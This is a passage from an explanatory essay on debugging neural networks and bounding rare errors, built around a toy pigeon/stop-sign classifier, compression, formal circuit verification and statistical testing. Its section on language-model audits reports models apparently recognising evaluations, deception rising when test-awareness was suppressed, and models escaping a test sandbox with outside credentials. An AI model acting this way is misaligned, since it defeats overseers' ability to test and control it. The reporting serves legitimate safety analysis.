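The engineer therefore removes it two times out of three, leaving g = x1 − 2·x2 − 0.1, which is provably correct because it never exceeds −0.1 on pigeons. This copy gives exactly the same score as the original on 99.98 per cent of all inputs, but the original still misclassifies the pigeon at (1, 1).

The residual here is the third neuron's contribution to the score. It averages about 0.0005 over all pigeons, far below the copy's margin of 0.1, but reaches 4 at (1, 1). An engineer who reported only the average difference between copy and original would miss the problem. Magnitude pruning would have kept the neuron, because its weight of 200 is by far the largest in the network, but would have started by deleting the weights of 1 that make the classifier work.

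A large residual doesn't always mean an error. If the weight of 200 were 50, the residual would still reach 1, ten times the copy's margin, and the two-line proof would fail, yet the network would never misclassify a pigeon. Wherever its third neuron is on, the copy's score is −1.06 or lower, so a residual of 1 can't cause an error. To see this, the engineer has to compare the copy and the residual region by region instead of taking the worst case of each separately.

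### Whether a short copy exists

Compression can help only if a network has a copy that is short and behaves much like the original. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that networks that do complicated things have such copies. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights, and people who fully understand the code still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

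Lillicrap and Kording's main example compares tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similarly compact way to judge a Go position. They suggest that the rules of good Go play are heavy-tailed, meaning that any small set of them leaves out a lot of information. They expect the same of image recognition, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. When they wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not understand even those compressed versions.

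Lillicrap and Kording present this as a conjecture. They allow that someone may find a language in which trained networks have short descriptions, or may prove that none exists. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that networks develop internal structure as they learn to generalise. It equates structure with compressibility, so a system has structure if the process that generates its observations takes fewer bits to write down than the observations themselves.

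Both views could be right about the same network. A compact set of rules might account for most of its behaviour, with many rare special cases left over. Those rules would help someone debugging the network, who wants to know its main mechanisms, but they wouldn't rule out a rare error, which could well be among the special cases. However, a correctness claim about pigeons doesn't require a short description of everything the network does. A short copy would be enough if it came with a firm bound on the behaviour it leaves out.

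Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, showed that some very small networks can be turned into readable code. Their program, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry some numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly on test data, then simplifies it. Most of these simplifications are changes of coordinates that leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so they have no residual. MIPS also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number, which is an approximation.

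MIPS then collects the hidden states that occur in the data and checks whether they form tight clusters. If they do, it labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers, which turns the network into a lookup table, and searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table. It produced a fully accurate Python program for 32 of the 62 simple tasks tested, which included adding binary numbers and summing the last few items in a list. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped the tasks that their networks failed to learn perfectly.

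The extraction failed on some networks because noise blurred the clusters, so a few entries in the lookup table were wrong and no simple formula fitted. Other networks kept information in continuously varying quantities, which a table of whole numbers cannot hold. Failures on networks this small suggest that the method is unlikely to work on a photograph classifier, although Michaud and colleagues regard many of the failures as near misses that better methods could fix.

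The binary adder studied by Michaud and colleagues is the best case for this approach. The network's hidden states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the output digit and the carried digit, and the extracted Python program used the method of carrying that children learn for decimal numbers. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a tool for proving programs correct, to show that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program. Their evidence that the network also adds correctly was perfect accuracy on a test batch of 65,536 samples. For numbers of ten binary digits, a computer could easily compare the network with the program on every possible pair, because there are only 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. For numbers of any length, somebody would have to prove that the hidden state never leaves its clusters.

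It is also unclear which copy counts as simplest. *Evaluating Explanations* notes that explanations can rank differently depending on whether simplicity is measured by the number of entities they mention, the length of their description, or the length of the shortest program that generates them. It also describes two research teams that explained how the same model performed an algorithmic task and arrived at contradictory mechanisms. Both accounts had seemed valid, so an account can evidently match a network's behaviour well without describing what happens inside it.

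### Which answers compression changes

The best-known measurements of how pruning and quantisation change individual answers come from Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. They trained 30 ImageNet classifiers without pruning and 30 more at each of several levels of pruning, and also tested networks quantised after training. For every test picture, they compared the compressed networks' most common answer with that of the uncompressed networks. They also counted how many of the 1,000 classes gained or lost significantly more accuracy than the network as a whole.

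| Version | Accuracy (%) | Classes affected unevenly | Pictures whose most common answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing 90 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy by about four percentage points but changed the most common answer on 10.27 per cent of the pictures. Hooker and colleagues found that classes that did worse than average lost far more than the others gained, and concluded that compression preserves overall accuracy by making the network worse on a few classes. A car maker who looked only at overall accuracy would not know whether pigeons were one of those classes.

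The smaller counts in the table need some caution. The test for uneven classes has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so about 50 of 1,000 classes should fail it by chance, and 58 or 68 is hardly more than that. Storing weights with 16 bits barely changes a network, yet the table shows 2,019 changed pictures, more than for light pruning, so some of the changes probably come from differences between groups of trained networks. Chance and group differences are much less likely to explain the steep rise from 50 to 90 per cent pruning.

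The affected pictures were difficult even for uncompressed networks, which classified only 39.81 per cent of them correctly, compared with 76.75 per cent of all test pictures. In a sample of 1,230 pictures, 85 people judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 per cent of the affected pictures and 9 per cent of the others. They found that 59 per cent of the affected pictures contained several objects and 44 per cent required a choice between closely related classes, such as two species of crab. For the other pictures, the figures were 40 per cent and 9 per cent. So some of the changed answers are not really errors. But unusual pictures are also where an engineer would expect a network to misclassify a pigeon as a stop sign.

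Hooker and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between unpruned networks and those pruned by 90 per cent widened on artificially degraded photographs. The pruned networks' accuracy was about 8 per cent lower in relative terms when only the brightness changed, and 40 per cent lower under shot noise, a type of random speckle. The researchers advise caution before anyone uses compressed networks in sensitive systems, including self-driving cars.

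Compression can change the explanation of an answer as well as the answer. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used four methods to prune up to 95 per cent of the weights of medical image classifiers, on two datasets in which some conditions are rare. The stability and faithfulness of the explanations depended mainly on the pruning method. Methods that use gradients to choose which weights to remove preserved the explanations better under heavy pruning. An engineer who debugs the full network and then ships a pruned one therefore can't assume that the earlier explanations still apply.

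Disagreement between a network and its copy is itself useful for debugging. Hooker and colleagues suggest using it to find unusual pictures for people to inspect. In the toy network, the pruned copy and the original disagree only on pigeons for which the third neuron is on, and the original misreads about 53 per cent of those. An engineer who checks only the disagreements will find an error almost at once, if the collection contains a pigeon that triggers a disagreement.

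### Copies that match only on familiar data

A copy that agrees with its network on every available example can still differ from it on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with transformers trained on two controlled tasks. One task used sequences of balanced brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, and the other was completing computer code. They simplified the networks' internal representations by keeping fewer dimensions or by grouping similar states into clusters, then compared the simplified versions with the originals on data like the training data and on data that differed from it systematically.

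The simplified versions were consistently more faithful to the original network on the familiar kind of data than on the new data. In some cases the original handled the new data and the simplified version did not, while in others the simplified version did better. A copy that does better than the original is dangerous for a correctness claim, because an engineer who studied only the copy would conclude that the network handles cases it gets wrong. Friedman and colleagues could see the gap because they designed the new data themselves, but no one has a complete list of the ways next year's road pictures will differ from last year's.

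The features in a sparse autoencoder never add up exactly to the layer's original numbers, and the remainder can be measured. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark studied this remainder in language models in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They found that a linear formula applied to the layer's original numbers could predict about half of the remainder and more than 90 per cent of the variation in its size. Larger and smaller autoencoders did poorly on mostly the same passages of text.

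These findings suggest that the remainder is far from random noise and that a larger dictionary won't eliminate it. They are fairly useful for debugging, because an engineer can predict which inputs the features will explain badly and examine those. But they don't give a bound. A formula that predicts the size of the remainder well on typical text may fail on the one passage that matters, and a small remainder in one layer can grow by the time it reaches the output if later weights are as large as the toy network's 200.

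### Running the copy instead

One way to avoid the residual problem is to replace the network with its copy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). Their method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that has learned to control something, then uses the tree as the controller. They proved that one tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong, and that another stably balances a pole on a moving cart. In each case, the tree performed as well as the original network.

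The tree makes the decisions, so it doesn't have to match the network everywhere. The network is used only to train the tree, and its mistakes remain in the system only if the tree has copied them, in which case the proof fails and the engineers find out. The pruned toy network would work equally well as a replacement. It differs from the original only in the far corner, where every input is a pigeon, so removing the third neuron fixes the error without affecting any real stop sign.

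Whether this works for a road-sign recogniser depends on how much performance the copy loses. Pong and pole-balancing need only a few numbers as input, such as the positions and speeds of the objects. Lillicrap and Kording expect heavily compressed systems to perform poorly on complex tasks. Hooker and colleagues measured losses consistent with this in networks that still had millions of weights after 90 per cent pruning. A tree small enough to prove correct might never confuse a pigeon with a stop sign but still miss too many stop signs to be useful.

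### Circuits that provably agree with the network

If the original network has to stay in use, someone has to bound how far its output can differ from the simpler copy's. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits in small image networks. They place a network and a copy of its circuit side by side, feed both the same input, and treat the pair as one larger network. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ for any input in a continuous region. The region contains every picture whose input numbers all lie within ε of their values in one of a few chosen pictures.

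The search for a circuit starts from the whole network and goes through its parts one at a time, from the output back towards the input. The provable version deletes a part only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network throughout the region. The ordinary version, which Hadad and colleagues call sampling-based, checks agreement only on the chosen pictures, in batches of three. They ran both versions on about 100 batches per network, then used the verifier to check whether the sampling-based circuits agreed with the network on the whole region.

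Of the four networks, one classifies small photographs (CIFAR-10), one handwritten digits (MNIST) and one German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The parts are neurons in the digit network and filters in the others. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the picture.

| Network | Allowed change ε | Average circuit size, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that agree on the whole region | Average time for a proved circuit |
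|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST, 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB, 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet, 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The paper gives the digit network's total as 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34. All the circuits from the provable version agreed with their networks on the whole region, as the method requires. The sampling-based version took less than half a second on average, but most of its circuits failed. The percentages leave out the 1 to 5 per cent of cases in which the verifier ran out of time on a sampling-based circuit.

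A circuit that matched its network on a picture often stopped matching after a change too slight for a person to see. Researchers usually support claims about circuits with the same kind of check as the sampling-based version, so a published circuit may be less faithful than it appears. Hadad and colleagues found a similar problem with patching. When they let the values outside the circuit vary over a realistic range, instead of fixing them at 0 or an average, only 33 to 63 per cent of the ordinary circuits stayed within tolerance.

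Adding parts to a circuit can make it less faithful. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x always outputs x. The last term alone reproduces this exactly, but adding only one of the two ReLU terms breaks the match. A search that deletes one part at a time therefore returns the whole network, because every single deletion breaks the match. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, which include checking changes to the input and to the patched values together.

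A certified circuit falls far short of proving that the network is correct about pigeons. For the classifiers, the main experiments bound only the correct label's score, within a tolerance of 2 for photographs and digits and 5 for traffic signs, so the predicted label could still change inside the region. Hadad and colleagues also tried a stricter condition on the digit network, requiring the correct label to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under this condition, 73 per cent of the sampling-based circuits passed, and the provable circuits needed 12.0 neurons on average instead of 5.2.

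Wider regions need bigger circuits. When ε for the digits rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the average provable circuit grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the sampling-based circuits passed any more. In the aircraft network, an ε of 0.01 required 7.9 of the 8 filters. So the copy stops being much simpler than the original well before the region covers anything like "all pigeons". Results from two tiny networks can't show whether Lillicrap and Kording are right about large ones, but the trend is what we would expect if they were.

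The verifier has to process the full network together with the circuit, which is a larger problem than the network alone. If a verifier can handle that, an engineer could probably skip the circuit and use the verifier to check directly whether the original network ever outputs "stop sign" in the same region. The certificate is still valuable for debugging, because it guarantees that the circuit is a faithful explanation of the network in that region. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models and expect their method to scale as verifiers improve.

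On the toy network, whether the engineer can remove the third neuron with a tolerance of 0.1 depends on the region. Around the pigeon at (0.97, 0.97), the neuron can be removed for an ε of 0.01, because redness and featheriness then add up to at most 1.96 and the neuron stays off. It can't be removed for an ε of 0.03, because the region then reaches the corner at (1, 1). A sampling-based check at (0.97, 0.97) would remove it in both cases. If the engineer extends the region to all pigeons and asks for the largest difference between the original's score and the copy's, the verifier returns 4, at (1, 1). The copy's proof therefore doesn't carry over to the original, and running the original on that point gives the engineer a witness.

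## Case reports: debugging and rare errors in systems in use

In the experiments on visualisation and compression, researchers had either planted the flaw themselves or could measure what a compressed copy left out. Engineers who maintain a working system rarely have either advantage. They have a few wrong answers and some tools. Most of what outsiders know about their work comes from case reports: interviews, audits of single models, and incidents that somebody happened to notice. A case report can show that a tool helped or that a fault exists, but it is a poor guide to how often either happens because the cases were not chosen at random.

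### What engineers do with explanations

For *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues watched 18 machine-learning practitioners debug an image classifier for an hour each. In the scenario, an intern has left behind a network that recognises ten species of bird, and the participant has to decide whether the company can release it. The researchers had chosen the training pictures so that the network learned to rely on the wrong features. For example, every picture of a gila woodpecker in the training set included a cactus, so the network used cacti to identify the species. Participants could consult heat maps, lists of the visual features that the network relied on for each species, and a table of which species it confused with which.

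Two thirds of the participants found bugs. The average was 3.5 bugs, each with a suitable remedy, and the best participants found seven. Balayn and colleagues left three experienced people out of their charts because these three, who found fewer than two bugs each, debugged in a way that didn't fit the tool.

One fault resembled the pigeon problem. The network had misclassified a single lesser goldfinch as a hairy woodpecker, and only two of the 18 participants, both experienced, proposed a plausible cause. The others pointed out that they had no second example to compare it with. Some less experienced participants thought such a rare error wasn't worth debugging, but more experienced ones disagreed because an error that is rare in the available pictures can still do harm.

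Another one-off error was easier to explain. The network misclassified one American goldfinch as a pine grosbeak, and participants could see from the heat map that the picture's brightness had made the bird look reddish. They already knew that the network associated red with grosbeaks. So one example can be enough to explain an error that follows from a general tendency of the network. The toy network's error doesn't follow from its general tendency, which is to treat feathers as evidence against a stop sign.

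Participants usually started from visible mistakes, and most thought to look for right answers reached for the wrong reasons only when the researchers prompted them. One participant decided after a few images that the network was biased towards colour, then looked only for pictures that confirmed it. Another worried that fixing one confusion would create new ones among the other species, which seems a reasonable concern about any retrained network.

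Every participant had the explanations, so the study doesn't show how many bugs they would have found without them. None of the participants was a bird expert. The sessions ended with proposals for repair, so nobody retrained the network to test them.

*An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) is a preliminary interview study of people who maintain neural networks. Its recruitment survey drew 228 responses, but it has so far produced only four interviews, all with academic researchers, one of whom had also worked in industry. The four relied heavily on printing intermediate values, writing their own scripts and checking by hand that the data had the right shape. They often traced bad results to the input data rather than the network. Zohra and Johnson conclude that existing tools often do too little to help people understand why a model misbehaves.

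One of the four described a model that was especially bad at identifying names that sounded like they came from a certain ethnic group. The researcher collected more data with such names and retrained the model. This is sensible debugging, but a better score on those names would not measure how well the model identifies names from groups nobody had checked.

Four people are too few to represent a profession, but their habits fit an earlier finding. Before building their tool, Balayn and colleagues interviewed practitioners and found that none of them used the automatic debugging methods in the research literature. The good results that researchers report for these methods may therefore be a poor guide to how a typical system has been checked.

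### Audits of large language models

Developers of large language models can inspect their systems more closely. Some of this inspection is white-box, meaning that auditors read or alter the numbers inside the model as well as examining its answers. They have a special reason to look inside, because a deceptive model might behave well whenever it recognises a test.

Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) describes an exercise at Anthropic, the company he runs, which develops the Claude models. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them made productive use of interpretability tools, which are used to study a network's inner workings. Amodei claims only that the exercise gave his company practical experience in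 finding and addressing flaws. Unlike auditors of an ordinary model, the blue teams knew there was a flaw to find.

White-box work has also found a problem that nobody planted. Developers describe how they tested each new model in a document called a system card. According to a summary of one such card on the technology site allthings.how, fewer than 1 per cent of the transcripts in Anthropic's basic behavioural audit of Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned evaluation. But when the auditors suppressed the internal activity that represents being under test, deceptive behaviour rose by more than it had in earlier models. The model may therefore have noticed it was under test more often than the transcripts mentioned it. Anthropic said the finding needed more work, and released the model in April 2026 without fully resolving it.

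This is probably the best case here for looking inside a network. The transcripts were reassuring, but the intervention suggested that some of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the test. However, suppressing activity inside a network may disturb more than the intended representation, and the result doesn't provide a list of the situations in which the model would deceive somebody. It does give the auditors reason to trust their behavioural tests less, which is useful for debugging.

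In its later assessments, Anthropic states how likely a problem is or reports what it found when it looked for one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties", where alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. The following month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that the company didn't know about. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The company also wrote that it had found no evidence of the most serious kind of jailbreak (a jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safeguards). None of these statements is worded or presented as a claim that a model is correct.

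In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic bases its judgement that such misalignment is "very unlikely" on four weaker judgements. It considers the misalignment unlikely on two grounds, its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones. It considers it somewhat unlikely on two others, its experiments with adversarially designed training and the training these models actually had. Whether the four weaker judgements justify the stronger one depends on how independent they are.

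Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent suspicion, or odds of 1 to 9, and each of four lines of evidence cuts the odds to a third. If the four are independent, the final odds are 1 to 729, a probability of about 0.14 per cent. If all four share one blind spot and so count only once, the probability is about 3.6 per cent.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique from outside the company, points out that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognises a test, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it doesn't write down. The critique praises the card's honesty about its limits. It argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, but doesn't claim that the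 model is unsafe.

Anthropic concedes in its list of limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. The second possibility is the closest parallel in these documents to the toy network's corner.

Events outside the audits have already changed one risk assessment. In July, Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, as very low. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low". The company cited greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This is the kind of small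 revision one would hope for from a company that treats its assessment as an estimate, and a proof could not be revised in this way.

The next release shows how much a repair can reduce an error and how hard that reduction is to measure. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

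The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is a large debugging success, but at least 55 counterexamples refute the claim that the model never leaves its sandbox. The size of the success is also uncertain. Mythos 5.2 and its sister version voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and some of the improvement could come from models behaving better when they suspect a test. Anthropic says this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company treats interpretability research as one source of evidence, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

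### How much to expect from looking inside

Amodei hopes that interpretability will do much more than this and provide a check-up, like an MRI scan, with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive. In April 2025 he bet strongly that it would reach this point within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of using it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. High-stakes users avoid AI partly because nobody can fully limit its behaviour, and Amodei thinks that better interpretability could greatly improve people's ability to bound the possible errors.

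Amodei's case rests mainly on the speed of progress. Researchers had gone from single neurons to features and then to circuits, and could follow some of the steps a model takes to answer a question. He acknowledges that much remained to be done. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small one may contain a billion or more. On those figures, the researchers had found about 3 per cent at most.

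Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, once held a similar view but gave it up. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he accepts the argument that interpretability is attractive because a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, while faking its internal processes seems much harder. But he objects that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability.

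Nanda thinks that neither meets the standard if it is applied evenly. The tools for reading a network make errors and miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what the network is doing to check them against. A model may have some clean structure together with a long tail of special cases. To show that no mechanism for deception exists, researchers would have to know how much of the model they need to understand, and Nanda asks whether 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent would be enough. He guesses that deception sits in the clean part, but he doesn't claim to know.

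One reader of the post answered that someone who understands 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. This is the same idea as replacing a network with its verified copy, and it would work for the toy network. Another reader doubted that anyone is close to understanding that much, because the explanations produced so far account for at most 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of a model that they address. A further reply was that the "understood" part might also carry unwanted behaviour, for example through features that don't mean quite what their labels suggest.

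Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. Amodei's target is a tool that detects most problems, while Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. A tool could easily meet Amodei's standard and fail Nanda's. Nanda later added a note that Amodei's essay doesn't go as far as calling interpretability the only reliable path. They do disagree about how research will progress, though Nanda says he isn't very confident in his forecast. The 2027 deadline has not arrived, but Anthropic currently uses interpretability as one source among several, which looks more like what Nanda describes.

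Google DeepMind has moved the same way. In March 2025 it announced that it was giving this kind of research a lower priority (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*). By December, Nanda (2025) was explaining in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to work that it could check on today's models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he favoured a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence, and praised probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and he doesn't expect anything else to do so either.

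### Faults that come to light on the road

Balayn and colleagues illustrate the safety risks of image classifiers with a news story in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving software mistook the moon for a traffic light. They observe that developers often discover such faults only after a system is in use. This one would have been hard to anticipate, because an engineer listing things that a car might confuse with a traffic light could easily leave out even an object as familiar as the moon.

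Once somebody has reported the fault, debugging is fairly straightforward. Engineers can add pictures of the moon to the training data and check that the new network no longer reacts to it. Showing that the repair covers every such case is much harder, because the moon can be low or high, white or orange, full or half hidden by a branch. A network trained to ignore the moon may also react to a round lamp behind thin fog.

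Engineers also hear about some kinds of incident more than others. A driver will notice a car that slows down for the moon on an empty road, but probably nobody will notice if the car mistakes a pigeon for a stop sign where it was about to stop anyway. Journalists choose stories that are odd or alarming, so news reports are poor evidence of which errors are most common. To calculate an error rate, engineers need both the incident count and the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the error could have happened.

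The toy network shows what can go wrong with a repair. Suppose a driver reports the pigeon at (0.995, 0.995), which the network misreads with a score of 0.905. The engineers trace the error to the third neuron and halve its weight from 200 to 100. The score of the reported pigeon falls to −0.095, so the network now gets it right. But the pigeon at (1, 1) still scores

1 − 2 − 0.1 + 100 × 0.02 = 0.9

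and the network still calls it a stop sign. The repair has reduced the errors from about one pigeon in 4,700 to about one in 12,200, if pigeons spread evenly. To remove them all, the engineers would have had to lower the weight to 55 or less, whereas any weight below 109.5 corrects the pigeon in the report.

Later reports may not reveal the mistake. Suppose a fleet of cars meets 100,000 evenly spread pigeons a year, and drivers report one misreading in ten. Before the repair, the fleet misreads about 21 pigeons a year, and the engineers receive about two reports. After it, the fleet misreads about eight a year, and the engineers have a 44 per cent chance of receiving no reports in a given year. They would be wrong to conclude from a year without reports that the repair was complete. They also could not calculate that 44 per cent chance without knowing how many pigeons the cars had met and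 how many misreadings drivers had failed to report.

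## Testing and sampling: how rare an error can be ruled out

Drivers' reports are a poor guide to how often a network errs, because nobody counts the inputs it got right. In a test, engineers choose the inputs and count them all. If they draw those inputs at random from the conditions in which the network will operate, they can calculate an upper limit on its error rate, even if they find no errors.

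### Counting clean trials

Suppose a network misreads a share p of all pigeons, and engineers test it on n pigeons, each drawn at random and independently of the others. The chance that it gets every one of them right is

(1 − p)^n

A clean run is evidence against any p that would have made such a run unlikely. By the usual convention, engineers reject every p for which the chance of a clean run is below 5 per cent. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that they can't reject:

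p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the error rate is at most about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion, engineers need three billion clean trials. If one error turns up, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 4.7 billion trials in all. The rule isn't sound in the way a verifier can be, because up to one time in 20 it gives a limit below the true rate.

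For the toy network, a test on 1,000 evenly spread pigeons has a probability of about 0.81 of finding no errors. The engineer can then correctly say that the network misreads at most 0.3 per cent of pigeons; the real figure is 0.02 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a misread pigeon, the engineer needs to test about 14,200. If a partial repair lowers the third neuron's weight from 200 to 60, the network misreads one pigeon in about 354,000, and the engineer needs more than a million for the same chance. Any weight above 55 leaves some error, but the errors become arbitrarily rare as the weight approaches 55, so no number of random tests can show that the network never errs.

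Safety engineers met this problem long before neural networks were common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA concluded that statistical testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability of life-critical software. If a flight-control program may fail at most once in a billion hours, then by the rule of three it must run for three billion hours without failure, which would take 342 years on 1,000 computers. Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, and found that these still need too much testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agrees that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

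One remedy is to use two networks and brake only if both report a stop sign. If each misreads one pigeon in 4,700 and their errors are independent, both misread the same pigeon only once in 22 million. Butler and Finelli object to assuming independence for separately written programs, because experiments can't justify it at such low failure rates. The assumption looks even weaker for networks trained on the same photographs, which probably make some of the same errors. Confirming the combined rate by testing the pair directly would take about 67 million pigeons, with none misread by both networks.

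The same arithmetic applies to whole cars. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to cover 300 million miles without one to show that it was no worse. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that comparing driverless cars with human drivers on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence, because existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that far, even under aggressive assumptions.

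Crashes of all kinds are more common than deaths, so they take less driving to measure. In a mailing-list exchange about the report, one engineer concluded from its graph that a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that the cars must face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A million crash-free miles on dry motorways would be poor evidence about icy streets.

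*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a later message on the same list, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Cars are built with precautions that give some confidence beforehand, and the more useful question is how much the driving adds. Suppose two engineers think that the toy network either never misreads a pigeon or misreads one in 4,700. One thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it never does, and the other 10 per cent. After 14,200 clean pigeons, those figures rise to 95 and 69 per cent. The message accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. The clean run is also only weak evidence against an error on one pigeon in a million, a possibility that neither engineer included in the calculation.

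### Steering tests towards errors

Random testing uses nearly all its runs on inputs that the network gets right. An early alternative is DeepXplore, which Junfeng Yang of Columbia University and colleagues presented in 2017. According to Scientific American's *When AI Steers Us Astray* (2018), DeepXplore feeds a network confusing inputs and monitors which neurons are active, so that testers can see whether every neuron has been checked. It found thousands of bugs that earlier tools had missed in 15 networks, including some for self-driving cars and malware detection. Correcting the networks raised their accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent on average.

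If every neuron had to switch on at least once, a tester of the toy network would have to try a pigeon in the corner, where about half the pigeons that activate the third neuron are witnesses. But the pigeon at (0.99, 0.995) also activates it, and its score of −0.1 is correct. A tester who chose that pigeon could satisfy the rule without seeing an error.

A directed search produces a pile of errors but not an error rate, because the inputs no longer come from everyday conditions. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of an input in everyday use and q(x) its probability in the directed test. Then

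error rate = average over test inputs of [p(x)/q(x) if the network errs on x, and 0 otherwise]

Each error is given less weight if the test made it more likely. For example, an engineer could draw 1,000 pigeons from the small square where redness and featheriness both exceed 0.98, which contains 0.08 per cent of all pigeons. The network would misread about 264 of them, so the estimate is 0.264 × 0.0008, or about 0.00021. This matches the true rate, and an estimate from 1,000 pigeons is typically within 5 per cent of it. But the engineer has to know about the square beforehand. The test would miss any errors outside it, and the estimate would then be too low.

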